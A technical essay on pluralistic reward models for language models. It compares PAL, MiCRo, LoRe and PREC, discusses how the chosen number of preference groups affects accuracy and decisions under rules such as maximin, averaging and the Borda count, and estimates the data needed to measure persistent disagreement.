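Bradley–Terry choices satisfy the condition if reward gaps are bounded, but the guarantee is useful only for small mistakes in β. Suppose we know that a gap lies between −3 and 3, its true value is 1, and we assume a β of 1. If the true β is 1.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.21, and the actual error is 0.1. If the true β is 3, as for the careful annotators at the start of this section, we infer a gap of 3 instead of 1. The formula then limits the error only to about 17, although no two gaps in the range differ by more than 6. The bound is weak because c is tiny where the logistic curve is nearly flat.

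Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than this calculation. They simulated people who planned too little for the future or overestimated their control over events, and small errors in the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were skilled could think they were trying to land somewhere else. As the researchers moved the assumed behaviour closer to the players' real behaviour, their estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

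The observer in this experiment had to infer only one number, and every player was aiming for the same pad. Hong and colleagues also combined the ten players' flights into a single model of human behaviour. Their theorem assumes that the data would identify the reward if the formula were correct, but an analyst who doesn't know each annotator's β can't rely on that. The results therefore support working on better models of human error, but they don't show whether an analyst could tell if ten people differed in skill or in goals.

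## How do reward models for language models respond to a different number of groups?

Developers usually set the number of groups before training and then judge the model by its held-out accuracy, the share of choices left out of training that it predicts correctly. Adding groups can raise this accuracy a lot, a little or not at all. But developers can't tell from accuracy whether the groups are right, because models with the same accuracy can sort people quite differently.

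Suppose half of a population wants formal answers and half wants casual ones. Within each half, equal numbers want short and long answers. Half of the test questions concern formality and half concern length, and people pick the answer they like 90% of the time. A developer fits a reward model with two groups. If the model splits people by formality, it will predict 90% of the formality choices and 50% of the length choices, or 70% overall. Splitting them by length also gives 70%. Two training runs with different random starting points could therefore reach the same accuracy with different groups, and two people grouped together in one run would have only a 50% chance of being grouped together in the other. The developer would describe the groups as formal and casual people after one run, and as people who like short or long answers after the other.

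### How four systems represent differences

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each person an ideal point in a space of possible answers. The closer an answer lies to that point, the more the person likes it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes. With two prototypes, one very formal and one very casual, someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers fairly formal answers. In a second version, PAL-B, what a person wants can also vary with the prompt.

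MiCRo is a mixture of K Bradley–Terry reward functions. A small network, the router, computes each function's weight from the prompt. The router doesn't use the annotator's identity, so MiCRo groups comparisons instead of people. Shen and colleagues also add a training penalty that pushes the weights towards equality, which acts like a prior that the groups are equally large.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test PREC, a method for robots such as powered exoskeletons. Users label short recordings of a robot's movement as good or bad. PREC puts each user in the group whose reward function best explains their labels, refits each function to its group's members, and repeats. Each user also has a small influence on the other groups' functions, which keeps a small group's function from fitting its members' labels too closely.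 PREC keeps the prior share of each group fixed throughout, which is another assumption about group size.

| System | What people share | What varies | How developers choose the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | K prototypes | Each person's weights | By hand or by cross-validation |
| MiCRo | K reward functions | Weights for each prompt | Before training |
| LoRe | B reward functions | Each person's weights | Before training |
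| PREC | K reward functions | Which group a person is in | By how many robot controllers they can validate |

Cross-validation means training with several values of K on part of the data and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest it for PAL, although they set K by hand for both of their main datasets. Because cross-validation selects K for predictive accuracy, the chosen K can grow with the sample, as the number of groups did in the bell-curve population. PREC's users instead choose K with cost in mind, because each additional controller for a medical exoskeleton adds to the cost of the software validation and clinical evaluation that US regulators require.

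### What happens with too few groups

A model with too few groups can be much less accurate when the population contains distinct groups. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 people from three groups, each with a single ideal point. PAL predicted 72.2% of choices with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. The two-prototype model placed one prototype near a real group and the other roughly midway between the remaining two, where nobody's ideal point was. A developer who didn't know how many groups there were might have been satisfied with 84% and described a group that doesn't exist. When each simulated person was instead a blend of three tastes, the two-prototype model recovered only two of the tastes.

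Chen and colleagues also used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They used a version in which earlier researchers had relabelled ten annotators' choices so that a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones, which made two the correct number of groups. The table shows accuracy for four versions of PAL, some of which kept the underlying language model frozen while others trained it too.

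| Version | One prototype | Two prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A, frozen language model | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| PAL-B, frozen language model | 51.5% | 79.5% |
| PAL-A, trained language model | 61.3% | 90.0% |
| PAL-B, trained language model | 60.0% | 92.8% |

From the first row alone, a developer would have had little reason to believe there were two groups, although the other rows show a large gain. PAL-A reached 73.0% with a different frozen language model. So, as with Eldagla and colleagues' null result, accuracy that barely changes as K rises doesn't show that people agree.

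### Real annotators give smaller gains

The improvement from 60% to 93% on Reddit TL;DR depended on artificial preferences. *LoRe* reports results on the same kind of summaries using real choices by 40 annotators, half of whom were new to the model at test time. With 100 training choices from each of the other 20, an ordinary single reward predicted 60.0% of choices, PAL 64.5% and LoRe 65.6%. With 150 choices each, the figures were 63.7%, 64.1% and 66.5%. PAL's advantage over a single reward was 4.5 points with the smaller sample and 0.4 with the larger one. The two papers used different versions of PAL, which may explain part of the contrast with the artificial data, but probably not most of it.

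Personal weights helped more on PRISM, where the average person supplied fewer than four training examples. LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for a single reward. PAL did almost as well as LoRe for people in the training data (70.8%), but for new people it reached only 59.0%, while LoRe reached 71.0%. Accuracy on people in the training data therefore couldn't have shown which way of representing people would work better for new ones. On Community Alignment, however, personal weights didn't improve Eldagla and colleagues' method.

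The gain also depends on how widely people's preferences vary. In another experiment, LoRe's developers simulated 1,000 users, plus 1,000 newcomers, by giving each person a set of weights on ten existing reward models, drawn from Dirichlet distributions with different settings. LoRe beat a single reward by 7.4 percentage points when nearly all users each followed just one of the ten models, but by only 2.8 points when people's weights were more mixed, and so more alike.

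MiCRo's results vary in a similar way with the training data. Shen and colleagues tested it on RPR, which contains judgements of answers on nine qualities, including clarity, factual accuracy and humour. The table compares its average accuracy on this test after training on three datasets.

| Training data | Single reward | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5% | 81.3% |
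| Preference-700K | 80.0% | 81.1% |

For the RPR and HelpSteer2 training sets, the researchers removed pairs on which all the qualities favoured the same answer, which increased the conflict that a single reward had to average out. Preference-700K is a much larger collection of ordinary comparisons, and after training on it the mixture led by only one point. Someone who saw only the first row would probably overestimate how much using several reward functions helps with typical preference data.

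A pluralistic method can score well without dividing people into groups. Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose between AI-generated images. They set K to 1, which gives everyone the same prototype, because the annotators had followed strict instructions and might therefore have expressed few differences of their own. PAL still predicted 70.5% of choices on the part of the test set that allowed a fair comparison, against 68.0% for PickScore, the best earlier model.

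### What happens with too many groups

Extra groups seem to do little harm to accuracy. When Shen and colleagues varied the number of MiCRo's reward functions, accuracy on RPR was lower with one or five functions and levelled off with more. The extra functions tended to receive low weights, and the best function for each quality performed about as well as before. A developer could therefore choose a large number of functions and lose little accuracy, but couldn't then report that number as the number of viewpoints in the data.

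The ten reward functions that MiCRo learned from RPR had only about three distinct profiles. Three functions were right more than 90% of the time on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy, but at most 33% of the time on creativity. Another six were right 71% to 90% of the time on creativity, but at most 34% of the time on factual accuracy. (Scores far below 50% mean that a function consistently favours the other answer.) The tenth did well on clarity, factual accuracy and humour but was close to chance on creativity. On HelpSteer2, five functions had about two profiles. Shen and colleagues suggest merging functions whose predictions are highly correlated, which they say makes the model smaller without reducing accuracy.

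One of their measures also tends to rise with K, even if the added functions are no more accurate. For each quality, they compare the single reward with whichever of MiCRo's functions scores best, and the best of several scores is partly luck. The RPR test has only 53 pairs that measure clarity. If ten functions were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 88% on those pairs. MiCRo's functions share a language model and make similar mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller. The accuracies in the table above avoid this problem because the router sets the weights without knowing the test answers.

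Extra groups also require more data from each person. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple version of PAL. Once enough people have taken part, the number of comparisons the guarantee requires from each person grows in proportion to K. Going from two prototypes to ten would take about five times as many comparisons per person for the same guarantee. MiCRo's router also needed more labelled examples when K was large. With four choices per person, as in PRISM, a developer may have to use a small K even if the population has many groups.

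### The same predictions from different groups

In LoRe, even perfect knowledge of everyone's rewards wouldn't determine the shared reward functions. For example, if one shared function scores brevity and the other warmth, Ana's weights might be 0.70 and 0.30, and Omar's 0.55 and 0.45. A developer who groups people by their largest weight would put both in the brevity group. But the shared functions could instead be two blends, one of 80% brevity and 20% warmth, the other of 40% brevity and 60% warmth. Ana's weights would then be 0.75 and 0.25, and Omar's 0.375 and 0.625, so the developer would put them in different groups even though their rewards for every possible answer are unchanged.

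The developer could not learn which version is right from further choices by Ana and Omar, because both versions predict the same choices. PAL has the same ambiguity, because a developer can move the prototypes further apart and adjust everyone's weights to keep the ideal points where they are. Each group's members, its size and the values a developer reads into it can therefore all change while accuracy stays the same.

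PREC puts each person in exactly one group, so Kim and colleagues could test the groups more directly. They simulated 30 users who each labelled 50 recordings, then used the silhouette score to measure how well PREC's groups separated the users' true preferences. The score compares each user's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

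| Method | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| K-means on users' labels | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

PREC clearly groups similar users better than k-means, a standard clustering method, especially when there are five groups. But a score of 0.64 isn't evidence that the population has two groups, because people spread evenly along a scale from casual to formal would score 0.63 if the scale were cut in the middle. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since PREC's simulated users varied in two directions instead of one, but the same caution applies.

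The silhouette score was highest with two groups, but PREC's advantage in serving users was most consistent with three or five. Kim and colleagues measured this advantage by how much users liked the movements of their group's robot controller, using results for the average user, the worst-off 30% and a measure that penalises inequality. The best number of groups depends on what they are for, as with the styles of formality in an earlier example.

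All four papers repeat some of their experiments, but they report only performance across the repeats. Chen and colleagues average PAL's accuracy over five random seeds, and LoRe's figures are averages over 20 random splits of the data. Shen and colleagues average the router's accuracy over five runs, and Kim and colleagues average users' satisfaction over three simulated populations. These averages don't show whether the same people are grouped together again when the seed, the data split or a prior changes. PREC's developers could test this by training it twice on the same people and calculating the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings. For PAL and LoRe, it would be better to check whether the same pairs of people still have similar rewards, because their weights can change without changing the model's predictions.

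### Groups that researchers define in advance

Demographic groups avoid this problem because their membership doesn't depend on a training run. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* tested how much the choice of group affects a language model's behaviour. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

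The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

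Several technical choices had larger effects. The table shows changes in toxicity relative to a model without fine-tuning, so more negative numbers mean less toxic output.

| Choice | Option with the larger effect | Option with the smaller effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points, −0.242 | Two points, −0.198 | 0.044 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep all ratings, −0.242 | Majority vote, −0.158 | 0.084 |
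| Handling of disagreement | Keep all ratings, −0.242 | Keep unanimous ratings only, −0.039 | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO, −0.159 | GRPO, −0.020 | 0.139 |

(GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several of the model's own answers with one another during training. The last row comes from models that the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.)

Replacing men's ratings with women's therefore changed toxicity less than keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote. A team that debates whose ratings to collect but takes a majority vote by default may be overlooking the more important decision of how to handle disagreement between raters.

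Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. Their results support keeping the ratings but don't necessarily support preserving the disagreement, because averaging the ratings for each response removes it and still reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Using only unanimous ratings may have worked poorly because raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so that method discards most of the data. The amount of data can't explain all the results, though, because picking one rating per response at random left as many ratings as averaging did and reduced toxicity by only 0.146.

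Ratings also vary a good deal within each demographic group. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within the six groups. Each person rated a response only once, so the ratings can't show how much of that disagreement is lasting. Smaller groups might be more uniform, but they would soon have too few people. Splitting the participants in two by country, gender, politics and ethnicity would create 16 groups with an average of 68 people each.

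GPT-4o-mini also judged every model by the same standard. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores can't show whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings. The experiment therefore establishes that the choice of group affects a model's behaviour, but not whether the resulting model suits that group.

### Is accurate prediction enough?

In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani argue that people need evidence of stability as well as accuracy before they treat a model's groups as real groups of people. They suggest checking whether the groups survive resampling, generalise to new questions, and predict anything that simple descriptors or a few earlier answers don't. They also want people to confirm that the name fits when a developer names a group after a value.

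These checks would detect the population that splits by formality in one run and by length in another. But stability alone is weak evidence of separate groups, since a model that divides a continuous range of tastes in the middle may divide it at nearly the same point every time. The checks on new questions and names are harder to pass, because their results can contradict the developer's description of what a group wants.

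Developers can reply that they only need good predictions. Freedman (2026) comes close to this view in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, which builds on LoRe. Freedman accepts that the shared reward functions are "not inherently interpretable", but values them because they make it easy to add new people. In Freedman's system, each person's reward model votes on which answer the chatbot should give. Replacing the shared functions with blends of them, as in the example of Ana and Omar, wouldn't change any votes. The functions therefore don't have to correspond to real values, but they do have to cover whatever people may come to disagree about later, which accuracy on today's choices can't guarantee.

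The reply is convincing if a system uses only each person's predicted rewards and developers look beyond average accuracy. In the population with four types, both two-group models score 70%, but one is no better than chance on length and the other is no better than chance on formality. The first would serve users who mostly care about length badly, while the second would serve them well. Reporting accuracy separately for different kinds of questions and people would reveal this difference without anyone having to decide which groups are real. Pairwise-calibrated ensembles, which aim to match how people split on each pair of answers, also avoid that decision.

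Accurate prediction is not enough if a developer uses the groups themselves, for example by publishing their sizes or giving each one a vote. If each of the ten functions that MiCRo learned from RPR had one vote, the six that favour creativity could outvote the three that favour factual accuracy, even though that ratio does not measure how many people hold either view.

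## Which decisions change when the groups change?

When every group gets one vote, the decision depends on how the developer divides people into groups, but with some other ways of combining preferences it doesn't. Suppose a developer must choose one of two policies, A or B, for a chatbot to use with everyone. All 100 people value B at 5, while 60 value A at 8, 30 value it at 7, and 10 value it at 1. Assume for now that the developer knows these values and can compare them between people, so an 8 is equally good for anyone.

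Policy A's average value across people is 7, and B's is 5. The maximin rule instead chooses the policy whose worst-off group has the higher average value. B's lowest group average is always 5, because everybody values B at 5, but A's depends on how people are grouped. The table covers every grouping that keeps the 60, the 30 and the 10 intact.

| Grouping | Average for A, people weighted equally | Lowest group average for A | Maximin choice | Average for A, groups weighted equally |
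|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 7.0 | 7.0 | A | 7.0 |
| 60 alone, 30 with 10 | 7.0 | 5.5 | A | 6.8 |
| 30 alone, 60 with 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | A | 7.0 |
| 10 alone, 60 with 30 | 7.0 | 1.0 | B | 4.3 |
| All three separate | 7.0 | 1.0 | B | 5.3 |

Maximin chooses B when the ten people have their own group. When they share one with the 30, the group's average of 5.5 for A hides their strong objection, and maximin chooses A. Putting individuals in the wrong group can also change the choice. If a model groups the ten with 25 of the 30, that group's average for A is 5.3 and maximin chooses A. With only 15 of the 30, the average is 4.6 and maximin chooses B.

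Splitting a group can only lower a policy's lowest group average or leave it unchanged. Suppose n people with an average of m split into groups of n₁ and n₂ people, with averages m₁ and m₂. Then

m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / n.

If m₁ and m₂ were both above m, the right-hand side would also be above m, which is impossible. So at least one new group has an average of m or less, and the lowest average across all groups can't rise.

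Maximin thus tends to select policies that everyone values about equally, like B, when the groups are finer. Mixture models often find more groups as the sample grows, so the maximin choice could switch from A to B even though nobody has changed their mind. Treating each person as a separate group avoids this dependence on the grouping, but the decision may then depend on a single person who misread the question.

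The average doesn't have this problem if each group counts in proportion to its size, because the total is then the same wherever the boundaries lie. A majority vote doesn't have it either, since 90 people prefer A under every grouping. But the average is reliable only if individual values are known and comparable. If the ten people's 1 and 5 were equivalent to 10 and 50 in everyone else's units, the average would favour B by 9.5 to 7.9.

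Rules between the average and maximin also depend on the groups. *Projection Optimization* (2025), by Xiong and Singh, treats maximin as the extreme case of a family of rules with a setting p. In the standard such family, the power means, a p of 1 gives the ordinary average, lower values give low scores more influence, and minus infinity gives maximin. If p is −1 and larger groups get more weight, A scores 4.6 with three separate groups and 6.8 when the 30 and the 10 are combined. B scores 5 either way, so the rule chooses B with three groups and A with two.

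### Why put the worst-off group first?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue for applying maximin to chatbots, which means making the lowest utility as high as possible. They prove that a chatbot trained on one shared reward must fall short of what it could have achieved for a group with distinctive preferences. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more unusual. Learning a separate reward for each group doesn't solve this by itself, because one chatbot still has to serve everybody. They adopt maximin, an egalitarian principle, because they want a model that "honors diverse user preferences without demonstrating bias towards specific groups such as minorities".

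In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college. Someone who thinks no number of small conveniences can justify such a loss has a reason to prefer maximin to an average.

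*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly argues that developers should keep different preferences separate while learning rewards, because later corrections treat only the symptoms. But it leaves for future work how to interpret and adapt the groups, and the answers can determine the outcome under maximin.

MaxMin-RLHF first learns a reward function for each group, using the same kind of repeated sorting and refitting as PREC, the robotics method. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The developer chooses the number of groups in advance.

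Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the original model, Tulu2-7B, when it judged by each group's tastes. The second figure in each cell is for the group that was the minority at 10 to 1.

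| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the minority does much better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the single reward, with no visible loss for the majority. But the gaps are smaller in the column with equal groups, which seems the fairer comparison because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning their groups from an even mix of users. The test used only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points.

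A more basic limitation is that none of the alternatives in the table maximised the average of the two groups' rewards. Training on everyone's pooled choices doesn't do this, and it can be much worse for minorities. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users value one answer at 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. Everyone values a second answer at 0.5. The second answer has the higher average value (0.5 against −0.1), but the first wins more comparisons because 90% of users prefer it. The MaxMin-RLHF results are therefore evidence against pooling, but they aren't evidence that maximin is better than maximising the true average.

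Chakraborty and colleagues state the egalitarian principle in terms of the worst-off individual, but their method protects the worst-off group. They simulated two groups and set the method to look for two, so it found the right ones. With real users, a two-group model might well put the 30 and the 10 from the earlier example in the same group if they agreed on most other questions, and maximin would then choose A.

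Too many groups would cause the opposite problem. Maximin doesn't weight groups by size, so a cluster of five careless annotators has as much power over the choice as a group of five thousand.

### Can comparisons show who is worst off?

Suppose the developer has perfect data on how each of the 100 people compares A with B, but no direct information about their values. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1, the developer can infer only the difference between each person's values for A and B. The 60 prefer A by 3, the 30 prefer A by 2 and the 10 prefer B by 4. If the ten people's values for A and B each rise by 10, from 1 and 5 to 11 and 15, every choice probability stays the same. But with three separate groups, A's lowest group average rises from 1 to 7, and maximin switches from B to A. The average still favours A by 2, because the change raises the averages for both policies equally.

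Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider any rule that combines different types of users' rewards for an answer into one score, and require it to rank the answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Such a rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. Maximin fails this requirement, and so does Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. (Strictly speaking, the cube of a weighted sum also passes, but it ranks answers in the same order.)

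The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Comparisons determine each type's rewards except for a constant, which can differ between types.
- The set of answers is rich enough for each type's reward to take any value within a range.
- The combined score changes continuously with the rewards, or never falls when they rise.
- An answer's score depends only on people's rewards for that answer.

The first assumption matters most for judging maximin, because other data could determine the constants. A developer could ask people to rate answers on a scale with shared reference points, such as "useless to me" and "as good as I could hope for", but would still have to judge that one person's "useless" is as bad as another's. Economists use the term "extended sympathy" for judgements about whether one person in one situation is worse off than another person in another. Such judgements are hard to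 make precisely, but the Pell Grant case is easy enough, because missing out on college is clearly worse than skimming an irrelevant paragraph.

So the theorem is a strong objection to maximin based on comparisons alone, but not to maximin as an ethical principle. The objection applies to reward functions learned from choices, as in MaxMin-RLHF. Which group counts as worst off is arbitrary unless the developer fixes each function's constant by some convention, and any such convention is itself a claim about who is worse off.

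The average can fail the same requirement if people differ in how consistently they answer, because a wrong value of β can change which answer has the higher average, as in the 60% example. Shirali and colleagues' result favours the average only because they assume the noise level is known.

A developer who drops the last assumption in the list can protect the worst-off group in another way, by minimising the largest regret. A group's regret is the gap in utility between its favourite option and the one it gets, so adding a constant to all of a group's utilities doesn't change it. The three groups' regrets are 0, 0 and 4 under A, and 3, 2 and 0 under B. The largest regret is smaller under B, so the developer chooses B. Chidambaram and colleagues have proposed a training method that minimises a form of worst-case regret.

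Regret still depends on the grouping, and also on which options are available. Suppose the developer adds a policy C that the 30 value at 10 and everyone else values at 0. The largest regret is now 4 under A, 5 under B and 8 under C, so adding C switches the choice from B to A, even though C itself is not chosen.

A developer can also favour a disadvantaged group without leaving the affine family, by giving its members more weight. Shirali and colleagues think unequal weights need a strong justification, but accept that policymakers may want to use them to reduce inequality. In the 100-person example, B would win only if each of the ten counted more than six times as much as anyone else. The developer would need to know who the ten are, so this decision depends on the grouping too.

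### When the developer assumes one group

Many developers fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons and train the chatbot to maximise it, without ever choosing a rule for combining preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers adopt this voting rule in effect even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

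This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer equals its actual win rate. If all answers face the same mix of opponents, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

An option can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than the alternatives. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so pooled training ranks it first.

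The Borda count also depends on how often the developer includes each answer in the comparisons. Suppose half of users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, 5. If the first two answers appear equally often and the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, pooled training ranks the second answer highest. If the third makes up 4%, the first answer ranks highest, because it beats the third answer 57% of the time and the second answer beats it only 52% of the time. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

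### A survey about electric vehicles

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in US surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle when they next bought a vehicle. The researchers divided them into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned towards neither party or refused to say (7%).

When every answer was equally likely to appear in comparisons, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, the Republicans' favourite. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

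Survey respondents did not compare answers in pairs, so the researchers calculated the comparisons by assuming that an answer's reward in each group was the logarithm of the share of the group that chose it, plus a constant. Under this assumption, the average reward also depends on the grouping. For example, suppose two groups are equally large, answer A gets 50% of the first group and 2% of the second, and answer B gets 20% of both. An analyst who treats everybody as one group will rank A higher, because 26% of people chose it, compared with 20% for B. An analyst who estimates each group's rewards separately and averages them will rank B higher, because its average log share is −1.6 and A's is −2.3. Dividing the Pew respondents by age instead of party could therefore have produced a different "best" answer.

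The example is also artificial because people were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone. Shirali and colleagues selected it to show that, with real patterns of disagreement, the Borda count and an average can produce different rankings. They report that the two rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the parties often gave similar answers.

Their wider analysis covered 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. For the other 80%, no change in sampling altered the ranking as long as every answer could still appear. Assuming a single group will therefore often leave the ranking unchanged, though this evidence covers only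 divisions by party.

### Guarantees for the average and for each group

The worst cases are much more serious. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

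(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If β is 5, this limit is about 2.5, so even the best method could deliver only 40% of the achievable average. When β is large, the distortion from pooled training can be about twice the limit. If training must also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit without dividing people into groups. It searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons, but it guarantees this only on average across the whole population. In the 100-person example, it would choose A, which wins 84% of comparisons with B, and leave the ten people at 1.

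*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer writes in advance. The groups may overlap, and the chatbot can treat people differently depending on their groups. Each group's benchmark is the best fixed mix of answers for that group. Brodkey and colleagues argue that this guarantee is more demanding than minimising the largest loss of any group, because a group with a smaller loss may still be far from the best it could have.

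One study tested its method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. It grouped people by age, gender, coffee expertise, parenthood and working from home, and also counted everyone together as a group. The group that did worst relative to its own benchmark had an average distortion (lower is better) of 1.08 with the study's method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learns what the whole population likes. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse than random for the worst-served group.

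The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so listing many groups adds relatively few. But a group with 1% of the population needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%. The guarantee applies to each group's average, which can hide harm to people within the group.

Giving different people different options can remove the conflict between the average and maximin. If the developer gives A to the 90 people who prefer it and B to the other ten, the average rises to 7.4 and nobody is below 5. But the developer has to know who the ten are, and a model that groups them with the 30 would still assign them A.

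## What makes these inferences less dependent on assumptions?

To find the ten people who would be better off with policy B, a developer needs several answers from each person, which usually means collecting a different kind of data. Other problems, which come from how analysts fit or summarise a model, are easier to fix.

### Asking people again

Repeated questions identify persistent disagreement, τ, and an option to abstain identifies how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues work out how many answers guarantee the right decision on every question in a set, where the developer must choose between averaging out the disagreement, personalising answers and asking for more information. Let |Q| be the number of questions, δ the acceptable probability of any mistake, and Γ the smallest distance between a question's true scores and the developer's thresholds. The guarantee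 needs this many repeat pairs per question:

n_R ≥ (32 / Γ²) × log(6|Q| / δ).

For 1,000 questions, a Γ of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, this is 3,200 × log(120,000), or about 37,400. For each question, it also needs about 150,000 anonymous answers and 2,300 answers with an option to abstain. The total is about 227 million answers, more than 900 times the number of votes LM Arena had collected by January 2024.

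The guarantee is conservative for three reasons. First, the proof keeps the error in τ below half of Γ, although any error smaller than Γ would leave the estimate on the right side of the threshold. Allowing the larger error would cut all three sample sizes by a factor of four. Second, the proof assumes that the errors in the repeated and anonymous answers add up in the worst possible way. Third, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded data and is therefore loose for most of them.

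Suppose every question splits evenly and has a τ of 0.25, and the threshold is 0.15. By a normal approximation, the developer then needs about 1,400 pairs per question for a 95% chance of getting all 1,000 decisions right. If the developer can accept a 5% chance of error on each question, or about 50 wrong decisions in total, 250 pairs per question are enough. The developer can also estimate the win rate from these pairs, so doesn't need separate anonymous answers.

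Pooling across questions saves much more if the developer needs only the average τ. For each question, the developer can ask one person twice and another person once, with new people for each question. τ is twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. Doubling the average gap over the 1,000 questions therefore estimates the average τ to within about 0.09, with 95% confidence. The table assumes that each answer costs ten cents, and its last three rows leave out the option to abstain.

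| Developer's aim | Repeat pairs per question | Answers in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 95% chance that all decisions are right | 37,400 | 227 million | $22.7 million |
| The same chance, by normal approximation | 1,400 | 2.8 million | $280,000 |
| 95% chance of being right on each question | 250 | 500,000 | $50,000 |
| Average disagreement only | 1 | 3,000 | $300 |

A compromise is to estimate τ for each question but pull the estimates towards their average. The analyst then has to assume how much τ varies between questions. With 16 repeat pairs, a question's own estimate has a standard error of about 0.24. If the analyst assumes that τ averages 0.05 and has a standard deviation of 0.1, the question's own estimate gets a weight of 15%. A question that deeply divides people, with a τ of 0.5, would then get an estimate of about 0.12 on average, and the developer would wrongly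 treat the disagreement as noise.

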